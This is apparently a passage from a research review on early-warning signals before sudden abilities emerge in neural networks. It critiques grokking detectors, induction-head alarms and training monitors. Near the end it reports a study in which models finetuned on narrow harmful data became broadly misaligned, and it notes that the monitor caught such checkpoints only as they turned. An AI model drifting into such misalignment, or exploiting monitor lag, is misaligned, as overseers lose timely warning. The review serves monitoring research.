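No published study appears to have applied the standard variance and autocorrelation test to a large language model's training curve. The test is well established, and *Anticipating AMOC transitions via deep learning* (2025) applies it to simulations of the Atlantic circulation, using windows of 200 time steps.

Public checkpoints are too sparse for measuring fluctuations in the loss. Each Pythia run has only 11 before step 1,000, too few to fill even one window. Developers log the training loss at every step, but each value comes from a different batch, and the learning rate is usually changing.

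A small version of the test would take little compute. Researchers could train small language models at a constant learning rate, record the loss on the same repeated sequences at every step, and run the analysis up to the point where the copying skill appears. Running the same analysis on models trained on text without repetition would give the false alarm rate.

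## Curvature and weight structure before grokking

A network's loss is a single number, while its gradient lists the slope of the loss for every weight. Several researchers have therefore looked for warnings of grokking in gradients, weights and internal activity. The boldest claims concern the commutator defect, a measure that Yongzhong Xu proposed as an early warning signal in February 2026.

### Two training steps in either order

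Pick two small batches of training examples, A and B. Starting from weights θ, take one step down batch A's gradient and then one down batch B's, and call the end point θ_AB. Then go back to θ and take the steps in the other order, which leads to θ_BA. If the slope were the same everywhere, both routes would end at the same point. On a curved loss surface, the first step changes the slope for the second, so the routes usually end apart. The commutator defect D is the distance between the end points, divided by the lengths of the two steps as taken from θ:

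D = ‖θ_AB − θ_BA‖ / (‖step A‖ × ‖step B‖)

Suppose a network has one weight, x. Batch A's loss is (x − 1)²/2, batch B's is (x + 1)²/2, and each step moves x downhill by 0.1 times the slope. Starting from x = 10, training on A then B ends at 8.09, and training on B then A ends at 8.11. The first steps on A and B are 0.9 and 1.1 long, so D = 0.02/(0.9 × 1.1), or about 0.02. Starting from x = 2, the end points are again 0.02 apart, but the first steps are only 0.1 and 0.3 long, so D is about 0.67.

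Xu interprets a rising defect as growing curvature. In this example, the defect rises 33-fold while the curvature stays the same, because the gradients shrink as x approaches the two minima. Gradients also tend to shrink once a network has memorized its training problems, so some of the defect's growth before grokking may have the same cause.

In *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, Xu measured the defect every 100 to 500 steps on five random pairs of batches and took the median. A warning is triggered when this median exceeds both 20 and 10 times its starting level, which is the median of the first three measurements. Each pair requires four extra gradient calculations. A network counts as having grokked once its accuracy on unseen data is at least 98% in three consecutive evaluations.

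One of the two tasks, SCAN, is to translate commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. The other, Dyck, is to give the number of open brackets at each point in a string of brackets, after training on only 50 strings. The networks had about 1.5 million weights for SCAN and 150,000 for Dyck, and Xu varied the learning rate at least 100-fold across runs.

Of 13 SCAN runs, 12 grokked. In 11 of those, the alarm was triggered 800 to 112,000 steps before grokking. The other run grokked at step 2,500 and never triggered the alarm. Of 16 Dyck runs, 15 grokked. The paper reports advance warning in 14 runs in some places and 15 in others. Its run-by-run table lists 15, with warnings 200 to 65,000 steps before grokking.

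### Comparison with an alarm clock

Xu also fitted a power law, lead = C·t^α, where t is the step at which the network groks. The exponent α was 1.18 for SCAN, 1.13 for Dyck and 1.27 in related work on clock arithmetic. With an exponent above 1, a run that takes ten times as long to grok has more than ten times the lead. Xu concludes that the signal is most useful in slow runs, where waiting is most burdensome.

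But an alarm that went off at the same early step c in every run, regardless of the network's state, would produce this pattern too. If a network groks at step t, the alarm's lead is t − c. When t grows by 1%, the lead grows by about t/(t − c)%, which is always more than 1%. With c = 1,000, the lead is 9,000 steps for a network that groks at step 10,000 and 99,000 steps, or 11 times as long, for one that groks at step 100,000.

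If you replace all 11 of Xu's alarm times for SCAN with step 1,000 and refit the power law, the exponent is 1.21 and the fit is about as close as before (R² is 0.99 in both cases). The reported exponent is therefore not evidence that the alarm carries information about when a network will grok.

Runs that share a task and a learning rate are a better test, because a lower learning rate delays both the alarm and the grokking. In the three Dyck runs with a learning rate of 0.001, the alarm always came at step 200, but the networks grokked at steps 2,900, 4,400 and 7,500. At 0.0001, the run with the earliest alarm (step 1,000) grokked last, at step 44,000, and the run with the latest alarm (step 13,500) grokked first, at step 29,000.

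In the 22 such pairs of runs in Xu's tables, the timing of the alarm was almost no help in telling which of two similar runs would grok first. The run with the earlier alarm grokked first in 9 pairs and second in 8, and in the other 5 both alarms came at the same step. The runs are too few to rule out a weak relationship, and infrequent measurements may explain some of the ties.

The leads also depend heavily on the definition of grokking. Another part of the paper defines it as first reaching 95% accuracy. Under that definition, the same three Dyck runs grok at steps 600, 1,400 and 1,000, and their average lead drops from about 4,700 steps to 800. Most of the original lead therefore came after these networks had reached 95% accuracy.

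### Tasks that the network never learns

The SCAN and Dyck paper reports no false positives in six control runs, which trained without weight decay. This means only that none of the six grokked, and doesn't show whether the alarm went off in any of them.

The companion paper *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (Xu, 2026) gives much more useful evidence on false alarms. It covers six formulas in clock arithmetic with 97 numbers. The networks grokked four of them, including addition and multiplication, but never grokked a² + ab + b² or a³ + ab. In 12 grokking runs at one learning rate, the alarm came 600 to 1,600 steps before accuracy reached 90%.

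On the two formulas that the networks never learned, the defect grew to between 30 and 50 times its starting level, well past the tenfold mark. It grew at least 513-fold in every grokking run, so a threshold of 100 would have separated the two groups. But that threshold comes from looking at the finished runs, and a higher threshold also gives a later warning. Early in training, the curves for the two groups overlapped. The defect also showed comparable growth on the four learnable formulas when Xu removed weight decay and the networks failed to generalize.

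Xu concludes that the study's geometric signals, even combined, could not distinguish the two kinds of task in advance. The defect may show that a network is reorganizing, but the network can finish reorganizing without gaining a new ability.

Besides raising false alarms, the method missed some cases of grokking in a sweep over six learning rates. The four learnable formulas grokked at every rate, for a total of 72 runs with three seeds per formula and rate, but only 43 runs had a detectable alarm and entered the power-law fit. At the highest rates, the defect peaked at only 20 to 60, close to the minimum of 20 for an alarm, and any alarm came at about the same time as the grokking.

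Another measure in the companion paper distinguished grokking runs from controls more clearly. Xu took ten consecutive changes in the weights, found the main directions of movement, and tracked the gap between the squared strengths of the second and third strongest directions. This gap shrank 15- to 111-fold before grokking in all 12 runs. Only one of the 12 control runs without weight decay showed a decline, and that run eventually grokked, at step 41,700.

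This result deserves a follow-up, but the comparison is confounded. The measure uses squared strengths, so it falls 49-fold if all the weight changes become seven times smaller. The groups also differed in weight decay, which affects how the weights move whether or not a network groks. Networks trained with weight decay on the two formulas they never learned would be better controls.

Other structural signals depended on the task. In clock arithmetic and Dyck, the path of the weights began to spread beyond one main direction before grokking. In SCAN, the path became more concentrated in one main direction during and after grokking.

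### Forcing the defect up or down

Xu also tried to change when networks grok. On the Dyck task, a single push in a direction that raises the defect moved grokking from about step 2,900 to 1,500, and repeated noise reduced the time to grokking by about 40%. Removing the part of each gradient that lay outside the network's main directions of movement delayed grokking to about step 4,500.

In SCAN, grokking occurred at about step 8,500 with repeated noise, but a single large push prevented it within the steps allowed. Removing part of the gradient delayed it to about step 28,500. The paper describes grokking as 32% faster with noise and 2.3 times slower with part of the gradient removed, compared with the fastest untreated run. That run grokked at about step 9,500, which would make the figures 11% faster and three times slower. The published figures instead match a baseline of about 12,500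 steps. Since the untreated runs grokked anywhere from step 9,500 to step 17,500, the speed-up from noise could easily be chance.

In clock arithmetic, pushes up to 500 times as large as a normal step made no difference, and all 27 networks grokked at around step 3,200. Restricting the gradient to 16 main directions stopped grokking in all 12 runs, but restricting it to 16 random directions also stopped it, as expected in a network with 290,000 weights. Restriction at 75% strength was more informative, delaying grokking by 600 to 800 steps for the main directions and by less than 50 for random ones.

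The main directions of movement therefore seem to matter for grokking, while the evidence that the defect itself causes grokking is mixed. A signal can warn of grokking without causing it, but none of these interventions addresses the false alarms.

### A detector with a measured false alarm rate

In *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026) report both detections and false alarms. At each step, they recorded the probability that a network gave to the right answer on each of 100 training problems, and summarized these probabilities with 19 percentiles. They then fitted a linear model to how the percentiles changed over a window of training. Their signal is the residual, the part of the change that the model doesn't reproduce. They count an alarm when the residual exceeds 10 times the run's baseline in two consecutive windows.

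They tested it on 17 new runs of clock addition, of which 5 grokked:

| Alarm threshold | Grokking runs detected | False alarms | Median lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times baseline, one window | 5 of 5 | 11 of 12 | 1,774 steps |
| 10 times baseline, two windows | 4 of 5 | 6 of 12 | 1,068 steps |
| 20 times baseline, one window | 2 of 5 | 3 of 12 | Not given |

At the middle setting, 4 of the 10 alarms were correct, compared with 5 in 17 if the alarm had sounded for every run. The 95% confidence interval for the median lead is 142 to 2,426 steps. On another set of seeds, the same rule detected none of the grokking runs and gave no false alarms, so the threshold doesn't transfer reliably even between seeds.

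The weight norm, which measures the overall size of the weights, predicted which runs would grok much better than the residual did. In one comparison, the norm ranked a grokking run above a non-grokking one 98% of the time, compared with 41% for the residual. Weight decay differed between runs and directly affects the norm, so the norm may mainly reflect each run's weight decay setting. In Howe's benchmark, a forecast based on the norm lost all its lead when interventions held the norm at levels where ordinary runs never generalize.

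Wang and colleagues also come closer than most to a direct test of stability. They disturbed the weights by the same relative amount at times of high and low residual, and measured how far the networks deviated shortly afterwards. The average deviation was 0.090 in four high-residual windows and 0.029 in five low-residual ones, so the networks were about three times as sensitive when the residual was high. Critical slowing down would show in the recovery time, so this result is not yet evidence of it.

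### Internal activity in fewer directions

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, looked at a network's internal activity instead. Just before its output, their network represents each problem as 128 numbers. The researchers measured how this activity varied across 512 training problems and split the variance into 128 independent directions. If p_k is the share in direction k, the spectral entropy is

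H = −Σ p_k ln p_k / ln 128

It is 1 if the activity is spread evenly over all directions and 0 if it lies in only one. An even spread over 44 directions gives about 0.78, and an even spread over 19 gives about 0.61.

In ten runs of clock addition, the entropy fell from about 0.78 at the start to an average of 0.609 when the networks grokked, around step 14,360. The paper treats this average as a critical threshold that every run crosses before grokking, but the entropy at grokking ranged from 0.584 to 0.654 across runs, so some networks grokked before reaching it.

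The reported average lead of 1,020 steps comes from a different rule, which flags a drop of more than 0.05 within five measurements (1,000 steps). This rule gave a warning before grokking in all ten runs, but in only five of ten on a harder task, combining rearrangements of five objects. The researchers attribute the lower rate to the shorter wait before grokking.

They also offer a formula for the number of steps left:

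steps left = 245,000 × (H − 0.609)^1.65

At H = 0.7, the formula gives about 4,700 steps until grokking. The 95% prediction interval extends roughly 6,000 steps either way, so the network might grok immediately or more than 10,000 steps later. The formula explains 54% of the variation in the remaining time, far more than a similar formula based on the weight norm.

The paper's much lower average forecasting error, 4.1%, applies to forecasts made just before grokking. The claimed 12,370 steps of advance warning are counted from the first forecast within 20% of the true grokking time, and nobody can identify that forecast until the network has grokked. The threshold also rose to 0.655 in the rearrangement task, so a forecaster would need earlier grokking runs on the same task to set it.

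To test whether the falling entropy matters, Truong and colleagues blended each problem's internal representation with 10% of another's throughout training. This delayed grokking by an average of 5,020 steps, and by 8,304 when they also kept the weight norm on its usual course. They acknowledge that the blending may have disrupted training in other ways.

The most important control is a plain network without attention, trained on clock addition with 41 numbers. Its entropy fell from 0.76 to 0.15, far below the supposed threshold, but the network did not grok in 80,000 steps. A network with attention grokked on the same task at about step 1,600. Entropy can therefore fall even when a network learns a solution that works only on the training problems.

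A more specific measure did tell the two networks apart. In networks that grok on clock addition, the main directions of activity increasingly match the sine and cosine patterns that the finished solution uses. In the plain network, this match stayed close to zero. But as with the hidden progress in earlier grokking studies, researchers can measure this match only if they already know the solution.

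### A dimension that takes six networks to measure

In *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers*, Ping Wang (2026) used a model of earthquakes. Wang assigned the components of a gradient to points in an artificial web of connections. The largest tenth of the components exceeded a threshold and passed part of their value to their neighbours, which could push those neighbours over the threshold too. The size of the avalanche is the number of times a component passed on its value.

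He repeated this for networks of six sizes, with 6,635 to 115,003 weights, and fitted

largest avalanche ∝ N^D

where N is the number of weights and D is the dimension. Random, unrelated gradients give D = 1, so doubling the network doubles the largest avalanche. In clock addition with 59 numbers, D averaged 1.12 before grokking and 0.92 afterwards.

The paper presents D as an early warning signal because, 100 to 200 epochs before grokking, it separated networks that later grokked from those that didn't. At epoch 100, D was 1.02 for the networks that grokked and 1.75 for the others. But the two groups had different mixes of network sizes, and D depends on how avalanches change with size.

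D can't serve as an alarm for a single run, because calculating it requires networks of several sizes. Its fall through 1 is also visible only after each run's time axis is shifted and rescaled to the moment when that network grokked, since the networks grokked at very different times.

On a second task, XOR, D rose through 1 instead of falling. The networks trained on all four possible XOR inputs, so there were no unseen inputs on which they could grok.

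### Monitors that look for a known fault

Warnings work better when researchers know in advance what will go wrong. In *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced a fault into the training of a language model that uses 1 billion of its 8 billion parameters for each token. They rounded some numbers in the attention calculation so coarsely that the errors became biased.

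The researchers could derive what this fault should do to the weights. Biased errors push the weights in the same few directions, so their total grows in proportion to the number of samples, while the total of random errors grows with the square root of that number. Over 10,000 samples, the biased total grows by a factor of 10,000 and the random total by a factor of 100. The fault should therefore concentrate changes in the attention weights in fewer directions than in a healthy run.

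With the coarsest rounding, one measure of how many directions the weight changes occupied, taken over windows of 500 steps, had dropped to 51% of its healthy value by step 15,000. The same measure for the weights was still at 96%, because the weights accumulated over the whole run masked the recent damage. The loss was still falling at step 15,000 and began to rise only around step 19,000.

The monitor also provided a clue to the source of the problem. In this type of model, a router decides which parts of the network process each token. At step 15,000, the attention measure was about 13% lower than in the healthy run, while a separate measure of the router's behaviour differed by less than 0.6%. When the researchers changed a setting that affects the router, the router measure shifted much more than the attention measure did.

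Like the grokking experiments, these results don't establish the false alarm rate, although they come from a much larger model. With the mildest rounding, the attention measure was 9.9% below its level in the healthy run at step 35,000, but the paper marks a rise in loss only for the two coarser settings. The comparison also needs a healthy run with the same settings, which would double the cost of training if a developer had to produce one at full scale.

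## Forecasts of when an ability will appear, tested on runs where it never does

Huang and colleagues could build their monitor because they knew what a rounding error does to the weights. Nobody has comparable knowledge about most abilities, but researchers do know which parts of a network carry out the copying skill of language models and in what order those parts form. Howe used that knowledge to forecast when the skill would appear in individual training runs, and counted false alarms on blocked runs, which can never gain the skill.

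### How a model continues a pattern

Suppose a story has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and the model has just read "Mrs" again. "Dursley" is a good guess for the next word. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) explains how two attention heads in different layers produce that guess. A previous-token head in an earlier layer adds to each word a record of the word before it, so "Dursley" is marked as following "Mrs". An induction head in a later layer uses that record to find the word that followed the earlier "Mrs" and raises the probability of "Dursley". The method works for any pair of tokens, so researchers test it on random sequences that the model can't have memorized.

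Olsson and colleagues followed 34 models through training. Induction heads typically appeared between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, a narrow window, and the model's overall loss showed a small bump at that point. One-layer models never formed them, because an induction head needs the output of a previous-token head in a layer below. The researchers then changed the design so that every head could also look up a token by the one before it. With this change, one-layer models gained the skill and deeper models gained it earlier. This suggests that ordinary models can't gain the skill until they have learned the previous-token step, so that step may be a good place to look for a warning.

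The abrupt gain may come from the interaction of components that each develop smoothly. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) identified three such components by training small two-layer networks to match images with labels while holding chosen parts of their internal activity fixed throughout training. This resembles the earlier plateau example with two weights.

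### A date from the training settings

A rough date is available before training even starts. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that it depends on the batch size B, the number of sequences the model sees at each step, and the context size C, the number of tokens in each sequence:

steps until induction heads form = 574,000 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

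With a batch of 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens each, the formula predicts that the ability will appear at about step 2,800, after 46 million tokens. Doubling the batch size lowers the prediction to about step 2,200 but raises the token count to 71 million. Model size made no significant difference across models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters.

Predicted and observed dates had a correlation of 0.986. But the settings ranged from about 500 to 2 million tokens per step, and a formula can correlate very well over such a wide range and still be inaccurate for a particular model. For the Pythia models, the formula predicts a date of about step 390, or 0.8 billion tokens. Howe found almost no copying in them at 1.07 billion tokens, so the prediction is early by roughly a fifth or more.

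The formula also gives the same date for every run with the same settings. This matters little here, because the dates hardly varied when Aoyama and colleagues repeated six of their settings with three seeds each. The timing of other abilities varies much more.

The same experiments show when induction heads never form. They didn't form when sequences were 16 tokens or shorter. In artificial text with longer sequences, their formation depended on how often a token recurred and how often the same token followed it as before. When 10% of tokens were recurrences, induction heads formed if the same token followed at least 30% of the time, but not if it followed 10% or 20% of the time. Researchers can use these conditions to set up training runs in which the skill can't develop.

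### Thirty runs with identical settings

To test whether it is possible to predict when an ability will appear in an individual run, Howe trained 30 small two-layer models that differed only in their seed. The models learned an artificial language in which each token depends on the one before it and stretches of text recur at varying distances. The distances vary so that a model can't learn to copy the token a fixed number of places back, a shortcut that an earlier version of the experiment allowed.

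Howe counted the skill as present once, in two consecutive tests, the loss on the second copy of a random sequence was at least 2 below the loss on the first. A difference of 2 means the right token is about seven times as probable on the second copy as on the first. The 30 runs reached this point between steps 5,650 and 7,400.

The alarm went off when a first-layer head gave at least 10% of its attention to the preceding token. Howe compared the order in which the alarms went off with the order in which the skill appeared, using a rank correlation that equals 1 if the two orders are identical. The correlation was 0.977 (95% confidence interval 0.911 to 0.995). The median lead time was 975 steps, about 15% of the time the skill took to appear.

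An alarm based on the training loss ranked the runs equally well, also with a correlation of 0.977, after Howe had chosen the best threshold in hindsight. But its median lead was only 50 steps, and at worst it came 25 steps after the skill appeared. The loss drops because the model has started to copy, so this alarm detects the skill as it appears. Howe had planned to compare the two signals by correlation alone, and reports that this was a mistake. Correlations should be reported with lead times, because an alarm that comes too late can have as high a correlation as one that comes in time.

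The faint copying that models showed before the jump was useless for timing, with a correlation of −0.03.

These results are much stronger than those for the commutator defect. Howe also turned the alarm into a forecast with a margin of error. He used 15 of the runs to measure how much the gap between alarm and arrival varies, and set an interval that should contain 90% of arrivals. The interval was about 300 steps wide and contained the arrival in all 15 of the other runs. Without the alarm, someone who had seen the earlier runs could only have predicted the skill's arrival to within a range of 1,750 steps.

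### The same order in public models

Larger models that Howe didn't train show the same sequence. In the Pythia models, the previous-token score had reached 0.37 at 1.07 billion tokens, about ten times its starting level, while the induction score was still 0.02. At the next public checkpoint, the induction score was 0.93. OLMo, another open model, had a strong previous-token head at 8 billion tokens, but its copying was still below the threshold, which it passed by 12 billion. Its successor, OLMo-2, had the head at 1 billion tokens but entirely lacked the skill. It had both at 21 billion, the next checkpoint that Howe tested.

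This evidence supports the order of events but not the forecasts. Howe writes that public collections offer only one run per setting, overlooking the ten-seed Pythia runs of van der Wal and colleagues. But the checkpoints from those runs are too sparse to show whether different seeds gain the skill at different steps.

The order also depends on how many heads of each type one requires. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) measures when a model has 3 induction heads and when it has 30 previous-token heads. An OLMo model with about a billion parameters had 3 induction heads at 23 billion tokens, but 30 previous-token heads only by 117 billion. This doesn't contradict Howe, whose alarm needs only one previous-token head, but an alarm set at 30 would have gone off long after the skill appeared.

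Xu also found that the heads that do the copying change during training. The first and final sets overlapped by only about a third, and in one model the two strongest early induction heads had lost the pattern almost completely by the end. A monitor therefore has to search all the heads at every checkpoint, as Howe's does, because one that follows only a few chosen heads could miss the skill when other heads take over.

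### Runs that can't gain the skill

Many forecasts of new abilities have been tested only on runs in which the ability appeared. *A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning* (2026), for instance, compares predicted with observed arrival times in 3,200 artificial worlds, all of which reached the criterion. The comparison can therefore test the predicted timing but not how often the forecast gives a false alarm.

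Howe added 15 blocked runs to the 30 ordinary ones. Ten used the same language without any repetition, and five used single-layer models. The alarm did not go off in any of the 15.

In the ten runs without repetition, the previous-token head's score never rose above 0.061, well short of the 0.10 that triggers the alarm. Howe had expected the head to form anyway and cause false alarms. But in this language the current token is enough to predict the next one, so a previous-token head is useless without repetition. These runs were therefore too easy a test for false alarms.

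He therefore designed a language to trigger a false alarm. In this language, the next token also depends on the token before the current one, so a previous-token head is useful even if nothing repeats. He needed three attempts. One version was too hard to learn, so the models gained nothing from forming the head, and another contained so much else to learn that the models didn't learn to copy within the steps allowed.

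In the version that worked, the simple alarm went off in all 10 blocked runs, between steps 650 and 4,400. Ordinary text is closer to the trap language than to the simple one, because the last two words usually predict the next word better than the last word alone. The simple alarm made no mistakes in the first experiment, but that result would have been a poor guide to its behavior on real text.

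To prevent false alarms, Howe required both a previous-token head and a small amount of actual copying in the same test. Neither sign was reliable alone, since the copying measure also gave brief false alarms in 2 of 10 runs. The combined alarm gave none in the 10 blocked runs of the trap language or the 10 runs without repetition in the simple language. In 10 ordinary runs of the trap language, it predicted the order of arrivals exactly, with a median lead of 1,900 steps. Howe chose the combination before he trained these models, so he didn't select it to fit their results.

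The combined alarm depends partly on early traces of the skill itself, so it is more like a partial-credit test than the simple alarm was. It works only for abilities that evaluators can already measure in a weak form.

### From a fixed delay to a proportion

For his blind tests, Howe published the complete rule first, then trained new models with settings he had not used before and scored the forecasts once. He did this three times:

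| What changed | Forecast of the arrival | Arrivals inside the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Wider model, less repetition in the text | 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm | 10 of 10 |
| A new language of the simple kind | 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm | 9 of 10 |
| A new learning rate | 1.11 to 1.36 times the step of the alarm | 5 of 5 |

There were no false alarms on the new blocked runs in any of the three tests.

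The rule changed before the last test because Howe had found training settings that made the earlier one, which assumed a fixed delay between the alarm and the ability's arrival, fail. Halving the learning rate made the delay 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long. A delay of 975 steps would grow to more than 2,200, far outside the forecast. The earlier rule had passed two blind tests only because the changes in those tests happened to leave the pace of learning about the same.

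Howe then looked back over 80 runs with various settings and both kinds of language. The alarm typically came 84.3% of the way to the ability's arrival, and between 73.9% and 89.8% of the way in every run. The best single forecast of arrival is therefore 1.19 times the step of the alarm (1 / 0.843), with limits of 1.11 and 1.36 from the two ends of the range.

If the alarm goes off at step 5,000, the new forecast is that the skill will arrive between steps 5,550 and 6,800, most likely around step 5,950. The old rule would have given a much narrower range, from 5,825 to 6,125. If slower training delays the alarm until step 10,000, the new forecast is 11,100 to 13,600. The old rule's range would have ended at 11,125, only 25 steps into the new one.

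The rule that still works when training changes gives a vaguer forecast, with an upper limit 1.23 times the lower limit. Among the original 30 runs, the latest arrival was 1.31 times the earliest, so anyone who had already trained a few models with the same settings could have guessed almost as well without an alarm. The rule is more useful for new settings, where there are no earlier runs to go by.

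The blind test of this rule was also small, and its five successes out of five are compatible with a true success rate as low as 55%. None of the blind tests used the trap language, the setting that caused the most trouble, so the forecasts still need a blind test there.

If the proportion held elsewhere, the alarm would always sound with only about a sixth of the wait left. It would give a developer two weeks' notice, the length of OpenAI's pause, only if the ability took at least about 89 days of training to appear. Howe has no tested explanation for the 84% figure, but suspects that the skill competes with other things the model could be learning.

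### Why quiet alarms failed on grokking

Before turning to language models, Howe tried to forecast grokking in 466 training runs. Some runs trained small networks to do clock arithmetic, and others trained networks to recognize handwritten digits. In many runs he interfered with training, which changed the time until grokking by a factor of up to about 100.

Forecasting went well as long as training stayed the same. An alarm that combined several measurements of the digit networks gave a median warning of 10,400 steps, or 60% of the wait, and did not go off in networks that had learned the wrong structure. On new runs that Howe trained after committing to his predictions, the median warning was 18,000 steps.

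But the same kind of alarm failed when he fitted it to ordinary runs and tested it on runs he had altered. Like the forecast based on the weight norm alone, it relied on a pattern that his interventions had broken. Measurements of the norm had kept the alarm from going off in ordinary runs, but in altered runs they caused it to miss real events.

A simpler probe of what the networks represented internally kept working, with 4,400 to 16,400 steps of notice, but it tended to give false alarms in networks that resembled ones about to grok. The best compromise combined this probe with a range for the norm, which Howe took from earlier research on how grokking works instead of fitting it to the runs. The combination gave 12,400 steps of notice, 53% of the wait, and missed no event. Thresholds fitted on either the arithmetic or the digit networks didn't work on the other.

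This is a serious problem for any developer who wants to set an alarm using small models and then use it on a large one. Large runs nearly always differ from earlier ones in data, optimizer or schedule, and an alarm gives no sign when the assumptions behind it no longer hold.

Two other attempts failed outright. In the first, some of the arithmetic networks built all the structure that grokking seemed to need but still couldn't generalize. They showed more signs of progress than the successful networks did before grokking, and no alarm Howe tried could keep false alarms below 5%. The second used the spectral measure that had seemed to give 34,200 steps of notice, but it was mostly detecting Howe's interference with training.

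The language-model results are worth taking seriously partly because Howe reports failures like these. He lists each prediction that turned out wrong, including several about his own main result.

### How far the copying result reaches

The study is the best demonstration so far that a sudden ability can have a usable warning, but it covers only one skill in two-layer models that read artificial languages. The previous-token head was already known before Howe began, and nobody knows of a similar component for most abilities that worry developers. Howe did all of the work himself. His predictions have public time stamps, but in his own repository, and no outside party registered them. He trained everything on a single consumer graphics card, so other researchers could repeat the work cheaply.

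The false alarm rate is also uncertain. The combined rule raised no false alarms in Howe's 33 blocked runs, but that result is compatible with a true rate of almost 9%. Only 10 of those runs used the trap language, where false alarms are a real danger, and zero in 10 is compatible with a rate of 26%. At that rate, if one run in 20 gained the ability and the alarm caught every case, only about one alarm in six would be correct.

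An alarm based on induction heads might miss even abilities closely related to copying. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* describes models trained without any reward for predicting tokens that an induction head could have predicted. Their induction heads were fewer and weaker, and the usual abrupt change didn't occur. The models still learned to do tasks from examples in the prompt when the answer wasn't there to be copied.

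The alarm also doesn't rely on critical slowing down. It detects that the model has built one of two parts and predicts when the other will start to work. Howe didn't measure how fast a model recovers from a disturbance, and his forecasts don't require any rise in variance or autocorrelation. Early warning is therefore possible in this case without the theory of tipping points, and the alarm's success isn't evidence that the theory applies.

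Using the method on a large model would require finding the component that comes first, then training blocked models in which that component is useful for some other reason. Howe thinks a collection of such blocked runs is the most directly reusable part of his work. Developers could make such runs on a small scale by removing whatever in the training data rewards the ability. This is simple when the ability is copying, but it is hard to imagine which documents to remove to prevent a general improvement in finding software flaws.

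### Near-perfect detection, no warning

The loss alarm and the previous-token alarm had equal correlations but very different leads, and a similar difference appears in other work on monitoring. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) studied models that begin to misbehave broadly after training on narrow harmful material, such as bad financial advice. They measured how the internal activity of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters shifted along seven directions, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. Every ten steps, their monitor used these shifts to estimate how often the model would give misaligned answers.

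On kinds of training data new to the monitor, it missed 4 of 217 dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 5 of 251 safe ones. It would score a randomly chosen dangerous checkpoint above a randomly chosen safe one 98.9% of the time.

The monitor did much worse as a warning. Of the 24 runs that became dangerous, it flagged 4 beforehand, 16 at the checkpoint where they became dangerous, and 4 afterwards. The median lead time was zero. Nghiem and colleagues therefore recommend it as a low-compute way to decide which checkpoints need a full test.

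All five safe checkpoints that the monitor flagged came from runs that later became dangerous. The flags counted as errors because each checkpoint was scored separately and the model was still behaving well at the time. This scoring method penalizes early alarms, which are successes for someone who wants a warning.

De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, examined the same problem on a much shorter timescale, within a single response. Language models sometimes get stuck repeating themselves until they run out of space. The researchers marked the exact token at which each loop began, and trained simple probes to recognize an approaching loop from the model's internal activity. They set each probe's threshold so that about 5% of healthy responses would cause an alarm. For comparison, they also calculated how often alarms at random moments would come before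 the loop:

| Model | Loops detected at some point | First alarm before the loop | Same for random alarms | Median first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | 100% | 66% | 25% | 172 tokens before |
| Llama | 100% | 59% | 34% | 137 tokens before |
| Mistral | 99% | 26% | 17% | 108 tokens after |

The middle two columns count only responses in which an alarm went off. The three probes are equally good at detection, but on Mistral, most alarms went off when the model was already repeating itself.

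The usual scores can be misleading because a rule that never gives advance warning can still score well. One such rule flags the last token of any response that reaches the length limit, when a loop has already filled all the remaining space. Since every loop runs to the limit, the rule distinguished looping responses from healthy ones almost perfectly, slightly better than the probes did on Llama and Mistral.

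De Negri and colleagues also found that methods without trained probes, such as measuring how repetitive the text already is or how confident the model is in its next word, did little better than random alarms, or worse.

The probes that read the unmodified models also became less useful on types of prompts that weren't in their training data. The Llama and Mistral probes still detected almost every loop, but the share of first alarms that came before the loop fell to 20% for Llama and 12% for Mistral.

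## Looking for warnings across successive model sizes

Howe's alarm and the probes for repetition loops each track a single process over time. But a developer deciding whether to train a larger model has only the smaller models already trained, so any warning has to come from comparing them.

Model size can serve as the control parameter, r in the fold equation. Larger models may support a solution that smaller ones can't, much as a lake can stay clear only below a certain level of phosphorus. But each model starts from its own random weights, so nothing recovers from a disturbance between one size and the next. An unlucky seed at 3 billion parameters doesn't affect the 6-billion-parameter model. The autocorrelation between neighbouring sizes should therefore be near zero, whether or not an ability is about to appear.

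When models of neighbouring sizes deviate from the trend in the same direction, the cause is probably mundane. A straight line fitted to a curved series leaves several neighbouring models on the same side of the line, and models trained on the same flawed text share its flaws. Autocorrelation across sizes has no agreed meaning, and the theory of tipping points gives no reason to expect it to rise before a jump.

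Variance does have a meaning at a single size, but it depends on what varies:

| What varies | What the variance measures | Why it can rise before a jump |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | Luck in training | A few copies already have the ability |
| Question | Differences in difficulty | The model already answers the easy questions |
| Prompt wording | Sensitivity to phrasing | Some wordings already work |

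In all three cases, a plain count of successes would show the same thing. Suppose one model has a 1% success rate on every question of a test, and the next model has a 90% success rate on a fifth of the questions and 1% on the rest. The variance between questions rises from 0 to 0.13, but the average score also rises from 1% to 19%.

Variance across seeds comes closest to what the theory describes, because training models of the same size from different seeds is like measuring one system repeatedly. However, variance also rises when some runs fail and others succeed. It also takes the most compute to measure. Masuda's TIPMOC method used 100 measurements at each of up to 50 values of the control parameter, which here would mean training up to 5,000 models.

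### Eight models, five windows

Suppose a developer has eight models of increasing size, none of which has the ability yet, and applies the ecologists' method with a window of four models. The developer fits a trend to the scores, then computes the average squared deviation from it for models 1 to 4, 2 to 5, and so on up to 5 to 8. This gives five windows, and consecutive windows share three of their four models.

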